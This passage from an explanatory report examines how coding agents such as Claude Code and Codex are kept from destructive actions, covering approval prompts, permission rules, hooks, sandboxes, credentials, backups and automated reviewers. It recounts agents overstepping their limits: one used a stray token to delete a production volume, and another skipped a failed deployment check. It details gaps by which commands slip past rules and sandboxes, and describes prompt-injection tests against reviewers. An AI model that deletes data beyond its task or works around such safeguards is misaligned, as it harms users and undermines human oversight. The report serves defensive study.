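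Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing. People who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session.

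With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't risking their own code, and someone who thinks an environment is disposable may approve a command they would refuse at work. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic also had a product reason to publish, since the same post announced that automated review would replace manual prompts as the default on several plans. Although the experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, it is only a weak indication of how often developers do so in their own projects.

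Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to allow other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. This person prefers to do justified deletions by hand.

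These answers are consistent with the experiment. "Less likely" does not mean refusing, and a person who intends to refuse deletions still has to notice one. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". The respondents were volunteers, many from the researchers' contacts and online forums, and they reported their own habits, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

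Developers who review code carefully don't seem to review approval prompts more carefully than others do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, including destructive commands, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

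The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve without looking (70% against 43%). The study doesn't establish why. Heavy users may hear about more of these problems and face more prompts, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. A hospital shouldn't assume that its developers read prompts more closely because patients depend on the software.

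### When the text doesn't show the effect

Even a careful reader can judge only what the prompt shows, which is usually a command. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which uninformative prompts played a part. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In one Codex example, a request to replace a word in a file produced a chain of shell commands with an existence check, an error message, the edit and a search. Below the chain, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place.

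Prompts for `npm run migrate` and `make clean` have the same problem. The first doesn't show the address of the database it will change, and the second doesn't show the Makefile that determines what the command does. Reading the prompts more carefully doesn't help unless the developer also stops to look up the missing information, which few people will do for dozens of prompts a day.

### When the person can't judge it

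Even a person who understands a command can misjudge it, as Grigorev did with `terraform destroy`.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, replaced technical language with plain descriptions of what each action would do. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Among the 34 people asked to approve or reject every action, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Overall, this group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions.

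Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nothing real was at stake, either. Still, the result shows that a clear description doesn't make people limit an agent to the task they gave it.

Developers may do better with commands they know well, but expertise has limits. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), only two of 14 professional developers working with an AI assistant caught security problems that the task description hadn't mentioned. The study was small and looked at code, which people can reread before using it. One participant said that the same output wouldn't have been good enough at work.

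### Fewer and better prompts

The usual reply is that prompts fail because there are too many of them. People might take each prompt seriously if a system let routine commands through and asked only about risky ones. Products don't make this easy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review with little transparency or user control.

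Some evidence suggests that people would check commands more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. Testers missed more dangerous commands later in their sessions, and users do reject plans, which they see less often than commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But if only about one tester in six caught the danger early in a session, most would probably still miss it if the only change were fewer prompts.

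Yan tested the idea more directly with two other groups. For one group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and sent the other ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person for approval. Seven of the ten prompts should therefore have been refused, yet this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group that saw all 18 prompts.

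The remaining 35 people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for most categories, and when prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

This is evidence against the simple version of the reply, but it doesn't settle the matter for developers. A typical session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to produce the fatigue of a working day. The screened prompts also used the same descriptions as everyone else's prompts, and a warning that a model had flagged the action as risky might have changed some answers.

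The content of a prompt may matter more than its frequency. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply do both. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether an action can be undone and how, with an extra confirmation if it can't. For the hospital, such a prompt might show that the command will delete the appointments table in production and that the last backup is from 2 a.m. The harness would need to find those facts first, which it often can't do.

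Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is easier to understand as advice to treat such a change as a separate job, in which someone checks the target and the backup before approving anything. If "review" means answering one more prompt in a long session, the recommendation is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% figure.

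Another approach asks the user to confirm after the agent has finished its work. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and can discard all the changes. YoloFS still interrupts when a program tries to read something sensitive, such as a login key, because nobody can undo a leak.

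In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents working in YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, YoloFS kept the changes separate so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and with fewer interruptions. These tests show that users can reject a bad change, but not how reliably tired users would do so. YoloFS covers only files, so if an agent asks a cloud host to delete a database, the database is gone before the final review begins.

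## Permission rules, sandboxes, restricted credentials and backups

Some safeguards work even when nobody is paying attention, because they are set up beforehand. A permission rule can block a command before it starts, and a sandbox can limit what the command affects while it runs. A credential with limited access can cause a remote service to reject the agent's request. If all of these fail, a backup can restore what was lost.

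### Permission rules

A permission rule names a tool and usually a pattern. Claude Code's shell tool is called Bash, so `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push`. Deny rules block a matching command, ask rules prompt the user, and allow rules let it run without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first rule that matches.

Suppose our developer writes these four rules:

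```
deny:   Bash(aws *)
allow:  Bash(aws s3 ls)

ask:    Bash(npm run migrate *)
allow:  Bash(npm run *)
```

The first pair of rules is meant to block Amazon's command-line tool except for one harmless command that lists stored files. It blocks that command too, because a deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific. The second pair works as the developer hoped, letting most of the project's scripts run without a prompt but always prompting before a migration.

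Shells let people join several commands on one line with symbols like `&&` or `;`. Claude Code checks each command separately, so that permission to run `npm test` doesn't also allow a deletion later in the line. The line runs without a prompt only if every command is allowed or is on a built-in list of read-only commands, while a deny or ask rule applies if any command matches it. In an example from Anthropic, an ask rule for `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking, still triggers a prompt for `cd /tmp && git clean -f`.

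Claude Code ignores some programs that only run other programs when it looks for a matching permission rule. For example, it checks `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the tests with a time limit, as if it were `npm test`. It doesn't do this for tools that run commands inside a development environment, such as `devbox run`, so an allow rule for `devbox run *` also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete everything in the current folder. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

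In Claude Code, a deny rule still matches when a command starts by setting an environment variable, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones. Suppose the developer in our migration example has allowed `npm run migrate`. If the agent puts the staging address in front of the command, the allow rule probably won't match, and Claude Code prompts. If the agent leaves the address out and the command inherits the production one, the rule matches and the migration runs without a prompt.

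### Matching text and controlling effects

Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule compares the text of a command with a pattern, but there is usually more than one way to start a program, and other programs can do the same damage. For example, denying `rm` blocks the usual command for deleting files, but Python or a project's build script can still delete them.

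Sometimes a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever the Makefile lists under `clean`, so a permission rule that matches only the text can't tell a safe run from a harmful one.

Allow rules fail more safely than deny rules. If an allow rule misses a harmless command, the developer gets an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule misses a harmful one, the command may run. OpenAI's (2026) account of how its own staff use Codex includes sample allow rules for `kubectl`, the command that controls Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The rules let Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which only display information, without approval. They don't mention `kubectl delete`, so they don't let Codex run it without approval.

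A sample deny rule in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* forbids `rm` and suggests `git clean -fd` instead. That command permanently deletes files that Git isn't tracking, so anyone who follows the suggestion can still lose the only copy of a new file.

Rules about files have a similar weakness. In Claude Code, a rule against reading `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, applies to Claude's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Claude Code also checks where any link or Windows junction leads when Claude asks to open a path. That check wouldn't have saved the 48,000 files, because a script followed the junctions once it was running.

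Text rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes, because an agent that isn't trying to avoid a rule tends to write commands in the usual way. At DataTalks.Club, a deny rule for `terraform destroy` would probably have stopped the command. Grigorev would then have had to remove the rule or type the command himself, and either step might have made him look again at what the command would delete.

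### Hooks and removing tools

A hook can check a command more thoroughly than a pattern can. Before a tool call, Claude Code can run a program the team has written, called a PreToolUse hook, and give it the details of the call. The hook can refuse the call, force a prompt or skip the prompt. In an example from Anthropic, a short script refuses any command that contains `rm -rf`.

That example still only matches text, but a hook can also look up other information. The hospital could write one that checks the database address before a migration and blocks the migration if the address points to production. This would catch the inherited address that the allow rule missed, provided the hook reads the address from the same place as the migration script.

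A hook can block a command that an allow rule permits, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. A team can therefore allow all shell commands and use a hook to block a few of them, but any dangerous command the team didn't think of will run. If the hook crashes, Claude Code usually runs the command anyway, unless the team has set the hook's `onFailure` option to `block`.

A denial always takes precedence, with one exception. Claude Code supports mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside it. If a computer has no managed settings and the user hasn't logged in with a Team or Enterprise account, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or hook has blocked.

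Removing a tool altogether is more reliable. If a deny rule contains only `Bash`, with no pattern, Claude Code removes the shell tool from the list it gives the model. Claude Code then has no command text to match, but the agent also can't run tests or migrations.

Removing tools is more practical for connectors to outside services. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model tools from another program. If a database connector has one tool that lists databases and another that deletes them, a team can keep the first and deny the second. Each tool has a fixed name and purpose, so denying it by name comes much closer to controlling its effect. However, the agent may still be able to reach the same database through the shell.

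### Rules that developers can't change

A developer who finds a rule annoying can delete it from their settings file. Organisations can prevent this with managed settings, which an administrator imposes and the user can't override. Claude Code can receive these settings from Anthropic's servers, the software that manages company computers, or a file in a protected system folder. An administrator can use them to turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, or to make Claude Code ignore permission rules from any other source. Anthropic also documents a setting that blocks hooks defined by users and projects.

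When managed settings come from more than one source, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others, according to Anthropic. Suppose the hospital has put a file of deny rules on every laptop, and an administrator later changes one unrelated setting in the online console. The console ranks above the file, so the deny rules stop applying. Claude Code doesn't warn anyone, although its `/status` command shows which sources it used and skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

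Codex distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which set starting values that users can change during a session. Requirements can limit Codex's access, stop it from reading chosen files, and add rules that forbid commands or force a prompt. If an administrator mistakenly puts a limit among the defaults, users can still change it.

Managed settings also have to reach the computer. As of June 2026, if Codex had no valid saved copy of its cloud-managed requirements and couldn't download them, it started without them. A requirements file on the computer avoids the download. Claude Code doesn't wait for remote settings by default either, but its `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting stops it from starting until it has fetched them.

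### What a sandbox limits

Codex has one setting for what a command can touch and another for when the agent must ask. The first is the sandbox mode, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three:

- In `read-only` mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In `workspace-write` mode, the usual choice for local work, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there.
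- In `danger-full-access` mode, there are no sandbox limits.

The second setting is the approval policy. Under `untrusted`, Codex prompts for approval before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it prompts when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under `never`, it doesn't prompt at all. The two settings are independent, so a user can turn off prompts and keep the sandbox. For example, an unattended job can combine `never` with `read-only` to review code without being able to change it.

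By default, commands that Codex runs have no network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex must ask before editing a file outside the project or running a command that needs the network.

The operating system applies these limits to the running command and to every program it starts. Their main advantage over permission rules is that they work however the agent wrote the command and whatever a script does. One example is the command that ended in `~/` and would have deleted a whole home directory. In `workspace-write` mode, the operating system would refuse to delete files outside the project, but the command would still delete the three project folders it also named.

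The sandbox would also reduce the damage from the Makefile that deletes `src/` and `.git/`. Codex keeps the `.git` folder read-only even when the rest of the project is writable. The developer would lose the source files and any uncommitted work, but could restore the last committed version from the Git history.

Claude Code's optional sandbox similarly limits where commands can write and which hosts they can reach. Commands can still end up running outside it:

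- If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead.
- On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. It isn't available for native Windows commands, and the 48,000 files were lost through a Windows feature.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. Manual mode normally prompts for this, but an existing allow rule for the command also approves the retry. An administrator can turn retries off.

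If a developer chooses "don't ask again" for `npm run migrate`, the saved rule removes the normal prompt and also lets the migration run outside the sandbox, which the developer may not expect. Codex is stricter in one respect. On a Mac, it refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

The retry matters for our developer because the migration probably won't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy, a program on the same computer that checks each connection's destination. Most database drivers, the components programs use to connect to a database, don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a host the developer has allowed. Anthropic suggests running the affected script outside the sandbox and adding a rule that prompts each time. The migration, one of the most dangerous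 commands in the project, then runs with the developer's full access.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The program's file tools, hooks and MCP connectors run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the whole program inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to restrict those as well.

### Remote deletions

Even a sandbox that works perfectly can't limit what an authorised request does on a remote service. When an agent asks a cloud host to delete a database, the command on the developer's computer just sends a message, without needing to change any local files. The deletion happens on the host's computers, which the developer's operating system doesn't control.

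Network rules can block a request, but normally based only on its destination. Railway can receive requests to list volumes and to delete them at the same web address. The content is encrypted, and by default Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname. A network rule that lets the agent reach Railway to deploy an app therefore also permits deletion.

A company can set up its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. That proxy would need to recognise destructive requests to every service the agent uses, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing command rules.

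Another approach is to keep credentials away from the agent. Claude Code's sandbox can hide listed credential files and environment variables. It can also mask a credential by giving the command only a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key when the request goes to an approved host. Anthropic describes a similar design for high-security deployments, in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the key.

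Masking stops the agent from leaking the key but not from using it. If the agent sends a deletion request to an approved host, the proxy adds the real key to that request too. Anthropic separately warns about agents that have permissive credentials for an allowed domain.

The cloud version of Codex, which runs on OpenAI's servers, makes configured secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. An agent without the production key can't leak or misuse it, but it also can't do work that requires the key.

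### Narrower credentials

The service that carries out a request can also reject it, so the credential's permissions matter more than anything the developer's computer does to the request. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires.

For the failing migration, the agent could start with a read-only database login. It could examine the tables to work out why the new column already exists, but the database would reject any attempt to change them. The hospital would still have to control which patient details the agent could read.

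Testing the repair takes more access. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the owner of a table can both alter and delete it, and no permission covers altering alone. A login that can add a column can therefore usually delete the whole table, which makes it hard to let an agent run migrations without also letting it do serious damage.

The hospital can get around this by limiting where the agent's login works. The agent can own the tables in staging, where it needs to test the migration, but have no login for production. The deployment system runs the reviewed script there instead.

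Many companies also keep production in a separate cloud account. If an agent tries to delete a production resource with a staging credential, the provider refuses the request, even if the agent has the right identifier. If the PocketOS agent had been using a staging token, its wrong guess about its target would not have harmed production.

Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. Other team members can still deploy to it by pushing code but can't see its variables or logs, according to Abdelwahab. This can keep production passwords off most developers' computers, where an agent might find them.

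A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a forgotten file months later, though it still gives an agent its full permissions during that hour. The token the PocketOS agent found was long-lived. Railway's MCP connector avoids leaving tokens on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and Railway issues a short-lived token.

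This connector has a fixed set of tools, but if one of them deletes things, an agent can still use it on the wrong target. An agent that also has a shell and an old token can bypass the connector. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools means an agent can't go rogue is therefore too strong.

Codex always asks for approval before it uses a connector tool labelled as destructive. This safeguard depends on the connector's maker applying the label and on how the person reading the prompt responds.

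### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

If Grigorev had switched on deletion protection, someone would have had to turn it off before deleting his database.

A person may stop to think before turning off deletion protection, but an agent may treat the refused deletion as another error to fix, much as an agent in Anthropic's incident log skipped a failed deployment check. Deletion protection is therefore much stronger if the agent's credential can't turn it off.

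With delayed deletion, the service accepts the request but keeps the data for a while so it can be restored. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups too, according to Abdelwahab. The company said it would reconsider how its token page explains the different levels of access, but it didn't announce a new design.

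A reply to sungkhum in the Railway support forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed that the delay now applies more widely. Tom's Hardware also reported the change, but its article quoted Abdelwahab's post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In another support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to recover data by reattaching a deleted volume to a service. Railway's support bot explained that the volume stays frozen for 48 hours. To restore it, an administrator has to use a link that Railway emails after the deletion.

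The 48-hour delay protects the data, but the app can't use the volume until someone restores it. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening and nobody reads the email until Monday, the deadline for restoring it will have passed.

Railway also has a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators forbid certain actions across a whole workspace. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, it covered only two ways of making a service reachable from the internet, so administrators couldn't use it to forbid deletions.

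### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup doesn't help much if the request that deletes the database deletes the backup too. ScyllaDB, which runs databases for other companies, used to delete a customer's nightly backups along with the database cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, and customers can extend this to 60 days.

Customers can also turn this protection off, and the request that deletes the cluster can set how long to keep the backups. An agent with permission to make that request might therefore be able to remove both the cluster and its backups. The longer default protects against a simple mistake, but it doesn't replace a backup that the agent can't reach.

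Backups are safest in a separate account where the agent's credential has no permissions. The backup system needs permission to add new copies but not to delete old ones. Some storage services can also lock a copy for a fixed period. For source code, the equivalent is to push commits regularly to a server that doesn't let the agent rewrite history.

Point-in-time recovery can restore most of what the hospital's staff entered after last night's backup. The database logs each change, and the recovery system replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the deletion. Railway offers this for PostgreSQL and keeps the log in a separate storage area, but that area is still within Railway. A cautious customer would therefore check whether the token that can delete the database can also delete the log.

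Restoring a backup can delete other backups. When someone restores one of Railway's volume backups, Railway keeps the current volume but removes any backups newer than the one restored, so a person who picks the wrong date may lose a better copy. Railway first shows the restore as a proposed change, which gives the person a chance to catch the mistake.

These backups can be restored only to the same project and environment, so a team can't use one to practise a production recovery in staging. For that, it needs a separate database export that it can load elsewhere. Without practice, a team may discover a missing password or a damaged file only when it needs the data back.

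### One deletion request, layer by layer

Suppose an agent is working in staging and a login fails. It finds a Railway token in an unrelated file and decides to delete a volume, much as the agent at PocketOS did. It writes a command that uses `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to delete the volume, but the identifier in the request belongs to the production database.

| Layer | When it stops the request | When it doesn't |
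|---|---|---|
| Available tools | The agent has no shell or other tool that can send the request | The agent can use a shell |
| Permission rule | A deny rule matches the `curl` command | The request is inside a script that an allow rule covers |
| Hook | The hook recognises the deletion request and refuses it | The hook looks only for `rm -rf` |
| Sandbox: files | Commands can't read the file with the token | Nobody listed that file for protection |
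| Sandbox: network | The network is off, or a strict list of hosts leaves out Railway | The agent is allowed to contact Railway to deploy apps |
| Credential | The token works only in staging | The token covers the whole account |
| Deletion protection | Protection is on, and the token can't turn it off | Protection is off or unavailable, or the token can turn it off |
| Delayed deletion | It doesn't stop the request, but someone can undo it within 48 hours | Nobody restores the volume in time |
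| Separate backup | It doesn't stop the request, but the team can restore the data | The token can also delete the backup, or the backup doesn't work |

Some configurations ask a person, or an automated reviewer in their place, to approve the command. Codex's default settings block network access, so the agent asks for permission to run the command with it. An ask rule in Claude Code would also produce a prompt. The result then depends on whether the reviewer recognises the danger.

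If the agent sends the same request through an MCP connector instead of the shell, the rule about `curl` no longer matches, and neither Claude Code's shell sandbox nor Codex's command sandbox covers the connector. The team would need to deny the connector's deletion tool or write a hook for it. The last four rows of the table still apply because they depend on what Railway and the backup system do with the request.

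Those later layers can also fail together, because a single token with access to the whole account might be able to delete the database, turn off its protection and remove the backups. A team with such a token would reduce its risk more by replacing it with one limited to staging than by adding another rule about `curl`.

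## Automated review of commands

A second model can answer permission prompts in place of a person. This reviewer doesn't get tired, and unlike a permission rule, it can compare a command with what the developer asked for. It can still make two kinds of error, measured by the false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks). Making the reviewer stricter usually lowers the first rate and raises the second.

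### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed order of checks, according to Anthropic, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules. A call that matches a narrow allow rule runs without review.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.
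4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the job.

Suppose our developer has allowed `npm run *` but set `npm run migrate *` to ask. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let an agent run almost any code, including rules for package managers' run commands such as `npm run *`. Most of the project's scripts therefore go to the reviewer, while the migration still prompts the developer. A rule that allows only `npm test` stays in force, so the tests run without review.

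File edits skip review because, in Anthropic's view, routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a second model, and developers can inspect the edits through version control. That reasoning is weaker for files that Git doesn't track. The reviewer still checks edits to sensitive places, such as the `.git` folder and Claude Code's own settings.

If Claude Code recognises an `rm` command aimed at the home directory or a whole disk, it asks a person instead. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the command doesn't run if nobody answers. The cleanup command that ended in `~/` would probably have triggered this prompt.

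### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the developer's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also leaves out command output, because planted instructions usually enter a session there. A separate check scans the output and warns the agent about anything that looks like prompt injection.

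In Anthropic's tests of other inputs, the reviewer did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it also received the explanations and outputs. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The shorter input can leave out facts the reviewer needs. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the developer never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made up the name. Similarly, the default rules block production migrations, but for our developer's migration the reviewer may receive only "fix the failing migration" and `npm run migrate`, which don't show which database address the command will inherit.

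Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and shows the reviewer whether there is any work to lose.

### The fast filter and the second stage

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. Most commands pass this stage and run after a short delay. If the first stage flags a command, the model receives the same material again, reasons through it step by step, and makes the final decision. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described them, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

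The reviewer uses a list of block rules, exceptions and trusted places, which a company can adjust. By default it blocks `terraform destroy`, force-pushes, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the deletion of databases or similar resources that the agent didn't create and the developer didn't name.

A developer can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but has to be specific. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because the message must also name the branch. This requirement might not have saved the DataTalks.Club database, because Grigorev believed `terraform destroy` would remove only duplicates and could have approved the command by name.

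Developers can also set restrictions in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block pushes until the developer lifts the restriction. But instructions in the conversation can be lost in a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts, but only until the developer approves the next prompted action. Administrators can't change either limit. An unattended run usually has nobody to prompt. Claude Code originally ended such a run at the limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

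### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

Codex sends far fewer actions to its reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside the usual sandbox, and the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address, editing a file outside the permitted folders, and calling a connector tool whose label requires approval. Commands that the sandbox already permits run without review.

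*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

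The two designs therefore cover different accidents. Codex's sandbox lets an agent delete untracked source files in the project folder with `git clean -fd`, without review. Claude Code's auto mode sends the same command to its reviewer, whose default rules block it. Under default settings, both tools review a `curl` request to delete a Railway volume, in Codex's case because its sandbox has no network access. If a team has allowed network access to Railway, Codex may send the request without review.

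Codex's reviewer also receives more information. Its transcript includes relevant command output, and it can run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This information may show which database a command will reach, but it can also include hostile text from a file. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved by hand. That 99.1% measures accuracy only if the staff's approvals were correct, and Trębacz and colleagues give careless approval as one reason for building the reviewer.

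Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

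| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of blocked harmless calls from about 850 to about 40. But it also lets through roughly five of the 52 overeager actions that the filter had caught, so this slower, more careful stage accounts for more than half of the misses.

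The 0.4% figure is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses in 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 30% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

The results are uncertain for reasons besides chance. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. Employees of an AI company may also give their agents different work than a hospital's developers do.

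In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It might take "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or apply an earlier approval to a later action. Changes to the reviewer's instructions didn't fix this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

Even when the false-positive rate is low, most blocked commands can be harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed commands is dangerous. In 10,000 commands, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. A developer who saw that five in six blocked commands were harmless might start to override blocks without much thought.

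Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

### The August 2026 results

In August Anthropic reported a much better result from the tester study described earlier. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having them confirm every command it allowed would have raised the total only to 943.

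The false-negative rates of 17% and 11% don't show a decline, because they were measured on different kinds of actions. The planted commands were designed to be dangerous, while the 52 overeager actions came from agents trying to do what the user wanted. Overeager actions are harder to judge because the user may have said something that sounds like permission.

Anthropic also compared real auto mode and manually approved sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones.

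These are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A difference in how often each mode's sessions were flagged could alone produce a gap like this. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and five in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

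The comparison also wasn't randomized. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who chose it may have been doing less risky work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or show how well the model's grades matched human judgement. It reports that the gap appeared at every level of severity, which is some evidence for auto mode, but the figures can't establish that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

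Two outside groups also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

The other group, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. This is mostly a comparison of the underlying models, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no reviewer. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

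### A stress test with ambiguous requests

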